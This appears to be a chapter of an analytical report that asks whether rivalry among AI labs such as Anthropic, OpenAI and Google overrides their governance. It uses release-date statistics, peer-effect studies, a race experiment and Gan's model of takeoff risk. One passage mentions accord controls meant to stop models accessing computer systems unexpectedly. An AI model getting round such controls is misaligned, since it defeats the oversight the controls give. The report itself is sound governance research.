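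However, the Pentagon still has to put the replacements into use after signing agreements for them. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that American forces used Claude to help identify targets in Iran in March, despite Hegseth's ban. Anthropic therefore refused while the Pentagon still needed it, so the refusal tested the company's resolve less than it appears to have. The test gets harder as the replacements come into use, so a concession now would be better evidence of competitive pressure than one in February would have been.

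This interaction also complicates the comparison of labs under low and high rivalry. If *G* is the strength of a buyer's demand for fewer limits and *h* is how much that demand changes the effect of structure when labs have rivals, the gap between a mission-governed lab and a conventional one becomes

*b* + *dR* + *hGR*.

The last term is zero if either *G* or *R* is zero. Finding that the Pentagon had asked every lab for the same thing would not rule out override, because the request may have worked only through rivalry. The gap between Anthropic and the other three labs seems to have widened in the dispute, whereas a negative *h* would narrow it, but four labs and one demand are too few to estimate *h*.

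The Pentagon could remove this pressure more easily than the labs could. If it put the same two exceptions into every contract, no lab could win business by dropping them. Congress could achieve the same result by banning the two uses. OpenAI's request for equal terms would have removed the pressure only if Anthropic could have accepted those terms.

### The White House accord

Government can also make several labs more careful at once. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. The accord set no penalties or dates.

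The deadlines were set on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. The companies must also set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The controls should, among other things, keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

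If the companies keep their word, six firms with very different owners will hire safety auditors in the same month. That would not show that their structures make no difference, and neither do the contracts of July 2025. If the accord narrows the gap between conventional and mission-governed companies, it will probably be by making the conventional ones more careful, which would not be competitive override.

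The accord came partly from the industry itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought of it and circulated the draft, according to press reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it, and officials helped shape the text. So the head of a company with no trust or foundation proposed a restraint that would bind his rivals as well as himself.

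He may have wanted better safety, or to prevent something stricter. Sources at leading labs had told Axios in the spring that they were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). Fear of regulation is also a common cause, and it can produce parallel restraint even among companies whose owners care only about profit. It doesn't affect every company equally. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but their companies did not sign. Both are ordinary listed companies, like Google, Meta and Nvidia, so legal form doesn't separate those that signed from those that didn't.

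Rivalry could still return when the companies set up their audits, because each will choose its own auditor and write its own minimum standards. A company that picks a strict auditor may lose weeks on a release while a competitor with a lenient one loses none. The hiring dates will be of little use in detecting this, and it would be more useful to know whether the auditors can see unreleased models, whom they report to and whether a launch has to wait for their findings.

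## What timing can show

If the companies that signed the White House accord all hire auditors in December, the accord's published deadline will explain the timing. Most parallel conduct has no such deadline, so outsiders have to infer the cause from the dates.

A shared shock, such as a discovery or a new customer, should lead the labs to act fairly soon afterward and in no fixed order. A lab responding to a rival can act only after it has learned of the rival's move and had time to prepare its own. A lab keeping to its own schedule should act on dates predictable from its past actions.

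A lab may also be following its own release schedule. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Opus 5 model, details here* noted that Opus 5 arrived about two months after the previous Opus model, as earlier upgrades had. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the gaps between Opus launches from November 2025 to September 2026 were 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. Someone who guessed that each launch would come 60 days after the previous one would have been within three weeks every time, without knowing anything about OpenAI or Google.

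### Decision dates and announcement dates

Suppose Lab B announces on 1 March that it now tests its models for four weeks instead of eight, and Lab A announces the same change on 20 March. If Lab A needed six weeks to redesign its tests, it had made its decision by 6 February, so it wasn't responding to Lab B's announcement. Either something else led both labs to make the change, or Lab A heard about Lab B's plans early. A lab can be responding to a rival's announcement only if the time between that announcement and its own is at least as long as its preparation time. A long enough gap makes a response possible but doesn't show that there was one.

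A lab needs months to train and test a frontier model, but it can move the launch of a finished one by a few weeks, or even hours. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) states that Google's Gemini 3 "kicked off a flurry" of announcements, first Claude Opus 4.5 and then OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 came out on 18 November 2025, Opus 4.5 six days later and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Neither rival had time to build its model in response to Gemini 3. But OpenAI did have three weeks in which it could have sped up the release of a nearly finished model, so Gemini 3 may have affected when GPT-5.2 launched.

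Acts on the same day are ambiguous too. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex. A shared shock could explain the timing, but so could one lab expecting its rival's launch and keeping a finished model ready. Whether a launch was a response depends on when the lab learned of its rival's plans, which may be well before the public did.

OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises the same difficulty. OpenAI signed it within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, but even a rushed contract for classified work takes longer than that to draft, so the talks had almost certainly begun earlier. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same week as the Pentagon dispute, and that timing is similarly weak evidence that one event led to the other.

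Outsiders can sometimes find evidence that dates a decision better than a press release does, though not as well as board minutes would. Contracts and court filings carry dates, and job advertisements can show when a lab began to build a new team. Outside testers know when they received a model. A model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest material it learned from, gives a rough earliest date for the end of its main training.

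### Counting releases that fall close together

Before explaining why two labs released models in the same week, one should ask how often that would happen by accident. Suppose Lab A's rivals release 12 models a year between them, at random dates. Draw a seven-day window around each of Lab A's own releases, with three days on either side. The average number of rival releases in a window is

12 × 7 / 365 = 0.23.

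If the releases are independent of each other, the chance that a window contains at least one is 1 − *e*^−0.23, or about 21%. So if Lab A makes 15 releases, about three of them should have a rival's release nearby even if the labs aren't reacting to each other.

Now suppose someone counts eight matches (also an invented number). Chance alone would produce eight or more only about once in 200 times, so coincidence is a poor explanation. Rivalry could explain the count, but so could a shared schedule. If every lab avoids holidays and the months before a new generation of chips arrives, all releases could fall in the same half of the year. The 12 rival releases would then be packed into half the time, doubling the average per window to 0.46. About 37% of windows would contain a release, and eight or more matches out of 15 would happen about 15% of the time, so the count would not be surprising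 even if no lab paid any attention to another's dates.

Regular release schedules can also mislead. If two labs each release a model every two months and happen to start at the same time, their releases may match six times in a year. Those six matches are little more evidence than one, because the first made the others likely. Rivalry can also push releases apart, if a lab waits a week so that its launch doesn't get lost in the coverage of another lab's. So if releases match about as often as they would by chance, that doesn't prove the labs ignore each other.

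With real dates, the result depends heavily on what counts as a release. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) uses a list of 223 releases from ten labs, 27 of them Anthropic's. If Anthropic's share has stayed about the same, its rivals now release a model roughly every four and a half days, and nearly 80% of seven-day windows would contain a rival release by chance. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* lists even more models, including 32 from OpenAI and 18 from Google in 180 days. At that rate, 86% of windows would contain a release from at least one of these two labs. Even 15 matches out of 15 would then happen by chance about one time in ten, so the test could hardly ever detect anything.

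A narrower count is more informative. From February to July 2026, Anthropic launched seven models for general use. OpenAI's leading models in those months were GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 (in March), GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

| Anthropic's launch | Nearest of the four OpenAI models | Days apart |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6, 17 February | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February | 12 |
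| Opus 4.7, 16 April | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 7 |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 35 |
| Fable 5, 9 June | GPT-5.6, 9 July | 30 |
| Sonnet 5, 30 June | GPT-5.6, 9 July | 9 |
| Opus 5, 24 July | GPT-5.6, 9 July | 15 |

Only the launches of 5 February fall within three days of each other. If OpenAI's four releases were randomly timed over the 181 days, about 14% of windows extending three days on either side of a date would contain at least one, so seven windows should produce one match by chance. Extending the windows to seven days on either side gives two matches, the number expected by chance. These dates don't suggest that the two labs release models together more often than chance would produce, though seven launches are too few to rule out moderate clustering.

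Some of the dates are also debatable. Quartz (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 went first to paying ChatGPT users, and that developers would get it once OpenAI had different safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list GPT-5.6's arrival in ChatGPT as 9 July, but a few partners had it from 26 June. Using the earlier date would add a third match to the wider window. OpenAI delayed the full release at the government's request, so the July date is poor evidence of when OpenAI would have chosen to release it.

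### The reflection problem

Even clustering far above chance would leave the cause open. Members of a group may behave alike because they influence one another's behaviour, because they respond to one another's characteristics, or because they share the same surroundings and traits. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, the economist Charles Manski (1991) showed that researchers often cannot use data on how a group behaves to distinguish these explanations. He called this the reflection problem.

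In the lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) illustrated the reflection problem with an observer who sees a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. The image might cause the person's movements, the person might cause the image's, or something else might move both. The observer could not tell which is true by watching thousands of people in front of mirrors, without knowing something about optics.

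A simplified version of the algebra shows why more data doesn't help. Two identical labs both cut their safety testing after a new tool appears. Let *s* be the number of weeks the tool would lead each lab to cut by itself, and let *β* be the number of extra weeks a lab cuts for each week its rival cuts. Each lab's total cut *y* is then

*y* = *s* + *βy*, so *y* = *s* / (1 − *β*).

If the labs ignore each other, *β* is 0, and a tool that saves four weeks leads both to cut four. If *β* is 0.5 and the tool saves only two weeks, each lab cuts two weeks for the tool, one more week because its rival cut two, another half week because its rival cut one more, and so on, for a total of four again. In both cases, an outsider sees each lab cut four weeks and can't tell whether rivalry caused none of the cut or half of it. The dates would help if the labs cut in visible steps, but labs that anticipate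 each other would go straight to four weeks.

Manski also found that a researcher who doesn't know whom people compare themselves with cannot work it out from their behaviour. Anthropic might watch OpenAI alone, or Google and the Chinese labs as well. A researcher who chooses the comparison group afterwards can usually find one that fits the behaviour. Manski thought this helped explain why many economists could keep dismissing social influence while sociologists treated it as fundamental. Arguments about AI labs could last just as long if both sides rely on the labs' similarity as evidence.

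Manski named two sources of evidence besides behaviour: people's own accounts of their reasons, and experiments that assign people to groups at random. Nobody can assign AI labs to rivals at random, so the nearest substitute is an accident that hits only one lab.

### Shocks that reach one company

In the example of the two labs, suppose a fire destroys some of the computers Lab A uses for testing, which would by itself lead Lab A to cut three weeks of testing. If the labs ignore each other, Lab A cuts three weeks and Lab B none. If *β* is 0.5, Lab B cuts half as much as Lab A, and Lab A adds half of Lab B's cut to its original three weeks. Lab A ends up cutting four weeks and Lab B two. The fire therefore makes it possible to distinguish two cases that looked identical after the shared shock.

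*Do Peer Firms Affect Corporate Financial Policy?* (Leary and Roberts, 2014) applies this idea to corporate borrowing. Companies in the same industry tend to have similar leverage (debt as a share of assets). This could be because they copy each other or because they face similar conditions. To tell which, Leary and Roberts needed events that affected one company and not its rivals. They considered sudden deaths of chief executives, accounting scandals and oil spills, but decided against them because such events are rare and often affect rivals directly. BP's 2010 oil spill, for example, changed the rules and risks that other oil companies expected to face.

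They used share prices instead. From two to five years of each company's monthly returns, they estimated how its shares normally moved with the stock market and with the rest of its industry. They treated whatever this didn't explain in the following year's returns as the company's own shock. This step removed most of the shared movement, as the correlation between a company's returns and its industry's average fell from 0.37 to 0.02. The data covered 9,126 American companies from 1965 to 2008, or 80,279 company-years.

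A company whose shares do unusually well tends to issue more of them and rely less on debt. If its rivals then also reduce their leverage, even though the good news was specific to that company, they are probably reacting to the company. Leary and Roberts estimated that when the average leverage of a company's peers rose by one standard deviation, the company's own rose by about 10 percentage points, a larger effect than any other factor they measured had. Companies seldom reacted to a peer's good or bad luck unless the peer had changed its borrowing, which suggests that they were following its decisions. Smaller and less profitable companies followed the leaders, but not the reverse. The study can't show whether the followers wanted to learn from the leaders or keep up with them.

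The main doubt is whether the shocks still contained some shared movement, so Leary and Roberts also tested shocks to the customers of a company's peers. They chose customers that were in a different industry and bought nothing from the company itself. The effect remained, but it mostly disappeared when they replaced those customers with randomly chosen companies from the same industries.

Later work suggests that the strength of imitation varies. Kostova and co-authors, in *When Do Peers Matter?*, used the method in 47 countries and found an effect on leverage about half as large. Leary and Roberts found no reaction to rivals' shocks in research spending, which is closer to what AI labs compete on. But Machokoto, Gyimah and Ntim (2021), in *Do peer firms influence innovation?*, found that American companies raised their research spending by about 4% when their peers' spending rose by one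 standard deviation, and that leaders also responded to followers. So we can't assume that labs copy each other's safety testing just because companies copy each other's borrowing.

Nobody can yet repeat the study on the labs. The method needs at least 24 months of share prices, and SpaceX and Anthropic have been listed for only a few months. Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years, but their share prices depend heavily on advertising.

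A shared shock can still be useful if it leaves companies a choice. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its clients left at about the same time, and an earlier study interpreted this as imitation. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou (2021), in *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism*, objected that the clients had to leave because the firm was failing. They looked instead at where 527 of those clients went. A client's odds of choosing any given one of the four remaining big firms were about 17% lower if that firm already audited one of the client's slightly smaller rivals, possibly because clients feared leaks. The evidence is fairly weak statistically, but it points away from imitation, since competition seems to have made these companies less alike.

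A shock to one lab helps test for override because it changes the rivalry the other labs face without changing much else. In the earlier table of invented scores, a mission-governed lab and a conventional one both scored 3 for restraint under high rivalry, which was consistent with either override or an inactive structure. Suppose a strong competitor of both then suffers a setback. If competition had overridden the mission-governed lab's structure, that lab should recover most of its lost restraint and move towards 7, while the conventional lab moves only towards 4. If the structure was inactive, both should move towards 4. Seeing a lab react would show only that rivalry matters, so the test requires comparing the two.

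### Possible shocks among AI labs

The best candidate so far is the Commerce Department order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June 2026, three days after their launch. Fortune reported that the order barred Anthropic from providing them to any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available, and Anthropic restored the other two on 1 July, so its rivals faced a weaker competitor for 19 days.

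OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited release two weeks later, as officials had asked, because the model's abilities worried them as Anthropic's had. The dates alone might suggest instead that OpenAI had been hurrying out of fear of Anthropic, and became more cautious once that pressure eased and it could take more time.

The order therefore has the same flaw as an oil spill. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned AI developers in general that they might need to check their users' nationality. Even a shutdown that affected only Anthropic would have been hard to interpret, because OpenAI might equally have rushed to win Anthropic's customers while Fable was unavailable. Researchers would have to say in advance which reaction they expected. Nineteen days is also too short for a lab to change how it trains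 a model, though long enough for it to move a launch.

Technical outages are more clearly accidental, but they usually last only hours. They could show how quickly customers switch to another lab, which is a useful measure of rivalry, but a board is unlikely to reconsider its lab's testing policy in that time. An outage caused by a cloud company may also hit several labs at once.

A lawsuit over something every lab does, such as training on copyrighted books, is a shared shock even if it names only one lab, because the others could be sued for the same thing. Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins is more specific, since Google and Meta didn't start as nonprofits. However, Musk controls xAI, a rival lab, so xAI's behaviour during the case can't count as a reaction to outside events. A surprising ruling would be a better test than the start of a suit, because the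 court chooses when to rule and the labs can't fully prepare for it.

A delayed model could come closest to what the test requires. Suppose Lab B's next model fails its internal tests and is delayed by three months. If Lab A has a finished model and uses the extra time to test it further, pressure from Lab B had probably been shortening Lab A's tests. But Lab A can react only once it hears of the delay, so if its testing lengthens before then, something else is responsible, perhaps a chip shortage that slowed both labs.

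Shortened safety testing is the change that most worries critics, but it is also the hardest to use as evidence. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, down from months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. If rivals shortened their tests after that report, they might have been following OpenAI or have adopted similar automation. The cut would count as a lab-specific shock only if its cause affected OpenAI alone, such as the sudden loss of its testing team.

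Outside testers who work with several labs could help most here. They know when each lab gave them a model and when it went on sale, so they could compare how many weeks each lab allowed for testing models of similar ability. If Google and Anthropic both cut their testing only after hearing of an accident at OpenAI, that would be good evidence that they were responding to it. The cuts would suggest an override only if Anthropic had also started with longer tests than Google and shortened them by more.

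## Whether a lab follows rivals to learn or to keep up

If Google and Anthropic shortened their testing after hearing that OpenAI had done so, they might be following OpenAI, but the timing would not show why. *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, a company copies another because it thinks the other knows more. In rivalry-based theories, it copies to keep level with a competitor or to limit the competition between them.

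Copying a rival fits competitive override only when the lab does it to keep up. Lab A might cut its testing from eight weeks to four because Lab B's models, which were tested for four weeks, have caused no trouble. In that case it has changed its mind based on evidence. But if Lab A's directors still want eight weeks and cut testing because customers are leaving for Lab B, competition has overridden their judgment.

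A lab can only learn from evidence that already exists, so the timing of its change can be a clue to its motive. Say Lab B announces in March that it is cutting its tests from eight weeks to four, and releases the first model tested that way in May. If Lab A copies the change in April, it can't be responding to how that model behaved. It could still be learning, if it assumes that Lab B has private evidence that four weeks is enough. A later accident with Lab B's model would be more revealing, because Lab A should go back to eight weeks if it had been learning, but would probably wait until Lab B went back too if it was afraid of losing customers.

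### Whom companies copy

Researchers can rarely observe a company's motive, so they look at whom it copies. A company that wants information should copy whoever seems best informed, usually the largest companies. One that wants to keep its position should copy its closest competitors, whatever their size.

Asaba and Lieberman (1999), in *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?*, tried to tell these motives apart in the Japanese soft drink industry, where companies launched about 980 new products a year and copied each other heavily. In 1985 Nisshin Seiyu, an edible oil maker with a small drinks business, launched the first honey drink, which slowly gained popularity. The much larger Suntory launched one in 1986, and many others followed. In 1989, 28 companies introduced honey drinks.

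The study recorded launches by 48 companies, month by month, from 1985 to 1991. For each company and month, it counted how many others had launched the same kind of drink in the previous six months, which was the longest that marketing staff said it took to copy a product. It also kept separate counts of launches by the five largest companies, by companies of similar size, and by companies from the same original industry, such as brewing or dairy. Companies from the same industry tend to have similar resources and see each other as rivals. The overall count was meant to control for anything that made every company launch at once, such as a sudden fashion for honey.

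When the product was brand new, companies were more likely to enter if the top five had recently done so. Launches by companies of similar size or origin made no significant difference. In established categories such as canned coffee, the top five had no special influence, but companies did follow others from their own original industry. Asaba and Lieberman concluded that companies copied mostly to learn when nobody knew whether a drink would sell, and mostly to compete once they knew it would.

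The evidence for learning is stronger than the evidence for keeping up with rivals. If companies were defending their positions in established categories, similar size should also have mattered there, but its effect was not significant. Companies from the same industry may also think alike, a possibility acknowledged in the study. The overall count can't account for a shock that reaches only one group. If milk became cheap, all the dairy companies might launch milky coffee in the same spring without watching each other.

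If AI labs behave like the companies in the Japanese test, they should copy mainly to learn when a product is new, as reasoning models were in late 2024, and mainly to keep up when they release routine upgrades. Override would then be more likely in the upgrades. But the Japanese test could separate the two motives because most of the 48 companies had closer rivals than the market leaders. OpenAI is both a leader worth learning from and Anthropic's closest competitor, so we can't tell from Anthropic following OpenAI which motive it has.

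Machokoto and colleagues looked for the two motives in the research spending of 4,545 American companies from 1968 to 2018. To deal with the reflection problem, they used unexpected movements in rivals' share prices, as Leary and Roberts had done for borrowing. They compared how strongly different companies responded when their peers' research spending rose by one standard deviation.

| Type of company | Rise in its own research spending |
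|---|---|
| In an industry with many competitors | 4.4% |
| In an industry that a few companies dominate | 1.8% |
| Follower (less profitable, smaller or less watched by analysts) | about 4.5% |
| Leader | about 2% |

The difference between industries suggests rivalry, since companies responded more where they faced more competition. Machokoto and colleagues took the difference between followers and leaders as a sign of learning, because followers have less information, and concluded that learning was the main motive. The results do not fully support that conclusion, because the two differences are about the same size and a small, unprofitable company may follow the leaders because it fears failing.

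It is also unclear which row of the table describes AI labs. The study treated an industry as more competitive when its biggest companies held a smaller share of sales or assets. By that measure, a market with a handful of frontier labs has little competition, even though the lead in model capability changes hands every couple of months. Bustamante and Fresard found the opposite pattern for investment in general, with companies responding more strongly to their peers in concentrated industries. They also found that smaller companies with less precise information responded more strongly, and explained their results with a model in which companies compete and learn from each other at the same time.

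### An experiment on falling behind

An experiment can leave participants little to learn from their rivals by telling everyone the rules in advance. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a race for "technological supremacy". The analysis covered 338 participants.

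In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit in a round if both chose safe development and 2 units if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

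The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

A nine-round race, the average length in theory, shows why safety was hard to sustain even when the maximum risk was 90%. Two players who always chose safe would tie and earn 59 units each (9 + 50). If one of them chose unsafe once, that player would win outright and earn 110.4 units with a 10% risk of losing them, an expected payoff of about 99. The other would get 8.6. But if both always chose unsafe, they would tie, and each would have a 90% risk of losing their units and an expected payoff of about 7.

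After the first round, players chose unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general willingness to gamble would affect their choices, but neither prediction held. The clearest pattern in their later exploratory analysis was that players responded to each other. The odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Because both players knew the payoffs and risks, they had little to learn from each other about whether unsafe development was worth the risk. They may have been trying to keep up, or retaliating.

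Players who were behind also chose unsafe more often than players who were ahead, though this result is less certain than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing it again were slightly lower for those further behind.

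Still, the result makes sense, because a player who is losing has less to lose from a gamble. It also agrees with the finding that followers respond more strongly in research spending, though *Reconceptualizing imitation* (2023), a review of the wider literature, questions the assumption that weak companies are the ones that imitate. An AI lab that had fallen behind would be a sensible place to start looking for override.

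Meta and xAI, which have usually trailed the other three, have no trust or foundation for competition to override, so it would be more useful to follow Anthropic and OpenAI over time and compare what each does when behind with what it does when ahead. If Anthropic tested its models for eight weeks when ahead and four when behind, and Google's testing time didn't change with its position, that would be fairly good evidence that rivalry weakens the effect of Anthropic's structure. The experiment can't show this, because no player answered to a board. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment didn't test how people behave without one. And a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

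### How much of the speed comes from the race

Even a lab that never copied anyone might move too fast, because it wouldn't bear most of the damage if something went wrong. Gan (2026) built a mathematical model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* to try to separate this cause from the wish to win.

The model has three identical labs in a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A higher share gets the lab to the end of the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three. Otherwise, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that reaches the end earlier has a better chance of winning it.

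Suppose the labs are deciding whether to wait another month. If all three wait, each loses 0.25% of the value of its future profits because the profits come later, so waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard (Gan's measure of accumulated risk) by at least 0.25%. A lab that waits alone loses another 2.5% because it falls behind its rivals. It also removes only a third as much hazard, since the other two labs don't slow down. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

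In symbols, a racing lab stops slowing down when

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *V* is the hazard that a month's delay by all the labs would remove, *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting, *κ* is how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With Gan's values this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the condition is just *V* = *r*.

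Gan then removed the two causes of haste one at a time. The 37-month figure in the table is calculated from the model's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts the harm its own research could do to all three | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
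| Speed no longer helps win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The race adds 69 percentage points of risk compared with the common rule. Ending the contest for the prize first removes 63 of those points, or 91%. But if the labs first count the harm to each other, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and ending the contest afterwards removes only 27 points, or 39%. The order matters because the two causes, the contest and the disregard for harm to each other, multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm needs only a third as much temptation to speed up. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the added risk.

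These numbers depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the 50% research share and then set *κ* so that racing labs would pick it. So the model shows how strong the contest would have to be to make labs race through takeoff in 18 months, and how much longer the same labs would take under a common rule. It doesn't predict that they will race through it in that time.

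If the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and labs' disregard for the harm to each other becomes the larger cause. If that chance is below about 12%, or if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes labs choose the 50% share. The common rule's advantage is less sensitive to these assumptions. With a 36-month race, the common rule still stretches takeoff to 84 months, and the contest's average share rises only slightly, to 69%.

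Separating the two causes helps in thinking about override, since a lab that rushes because others would bear much of the harm is not giving way to rivals. A public benefit purpose, if it works, should prevent that kind of haste, because it tells directors to consider people other than shareholders. In the model, that alone would leave a 33% chance of catastrophe, because each lab would still want the prize. If just one lab slowed to the common rule's pace, its two rivals would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%.

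The labs in the model have no governance structures and learn nothing from each other, so the model can't show why a real lab followed another. It also leaves out income from customers during takeoff, which real labs need in order to pay for their chips. Including that income might make the simulated labs hurry to release models, or use more computing power for customers and less for research.

### How safety frameworks spread

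Labs have also followed each other towards caution. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. In such a framework, a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what protections it must have in place if a model has them. By December 2025, eleven other companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The eleven include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so they cover every kind of legal form.

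Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the company's policy encouraged others to adopt similar standards, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. OpenAI published its standards in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. That order is consistent with the two labs learning from Anthropic, and also with their not wanting to look less responsible than a close rival.

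But governments had also been asking labs for safety commitments. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments that officials had negotiated with lab executives (*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, 2026). That autumn the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the next summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs that month. The deadline explains the timing of these four companies much better than anything Anthropic had done 17 months earlier.

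But a request does not explain why only some companies complied. Four more companies later made the Seoul promise, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them that had not published a frontier safety policy, including the French lab Mistral and the Chinese labs Minimax and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had published documents with a narrower scope. The companies that complied may have cared more about safety, or had more to lose by breaking a public promise.

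The contents of the frameworks help distinguish the motives. A company that wanted to learn should have copied whatever worked best, including the difficult parts, while one that mainly wanted to satisfy a government or protect its reputation could stop once it had a respectable document. METR found that all twelve frameworks cover safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and how the company will update the framework. Only eight give conditions for halting a model's development, and only seven commit to testing thoroughly enough to avoid underestimating what a model can do. The eight include Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, so legal form doesn't explain which companies made the harder promise about halting development.

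*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks and calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would get 54%, three times the median score. The best practices were public, so if companies had been reading each other's frameworks mainly to learn, the median would probably be closer to 54%. Some practices may be too expensive for smaller companies or irrelevant to weaker models, but the low median still looks more like the result of companies meeting a request or protecting their reputations.

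Where the frameworks agree, the labs may have had a common source. Anthropic developed its policy with METR, which published a more general proposal later the same month, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR also offers example drafts and help to labs writing frameworks, on its page *Published company policies*. Two labs that used the same adviser could produce similar documents without either copying the other.

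None of these explanations is competitive override, because any change would have made conventional companies more like Anthropic. Rivalry may even have helped, because a lab that competes for cautious customers and safety-minded staff has a reason to match a rival's promises. Showing an override therefore requires evidence both that a lab copied a rival to keep up and that the copying made it less careful than its structure alone would have.

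New frameworks will be less informative, because California, New York and the European Union have begun to require them. How other labs respond when one loosens its framework should be more revealing. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, raises the concern that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

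## Reversed commitments and the pause pledge Anthropic dropped

Two labs that behave alike may never have wanted to do anything else. But when a lab loosens its framework by withdrawing a promise, the promise shows that the lab once intended, or at least claimed to intend, something different. This partly solves a problem in the earlier table of invented scores, where a mission-governed lab and a conventional one both scored 3 for restraint and nobody could tell whether the first had ever scored 7. An old promise is some evidence that it had, or would have, though we would still need to find out what changed.

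Pressure from rivals is only one possible reason for a lab to drop a promise. The lab may have learned that the danger was smaller than it had thought, or that it had drafted the promise badly. A government may have pressured it. New managers may not share their predecessors' views, or the promise may never have been sincere. The lab's replacement for the old promise helps distinguish some of these explanations.

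| Reason for the reversal | What the lab should do next |
|---|---|
| New evidence of less danger | Drop the safeguard whatever rivals do, and publish the evidence |
| A badly drafted promise | Write a clearer promise that is about as strict |
| Government pressure | Change what the government asked it to change, soon after the request |
| Pressure from rivals | Keep the promise for times when rivals do the same or are far behind |

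Simply counting reversals would be misleading. It would make the labs that had promised the most look the worst, because a lab that never promised to pause has no such promise to withdraw.

### What Anthropic had promised

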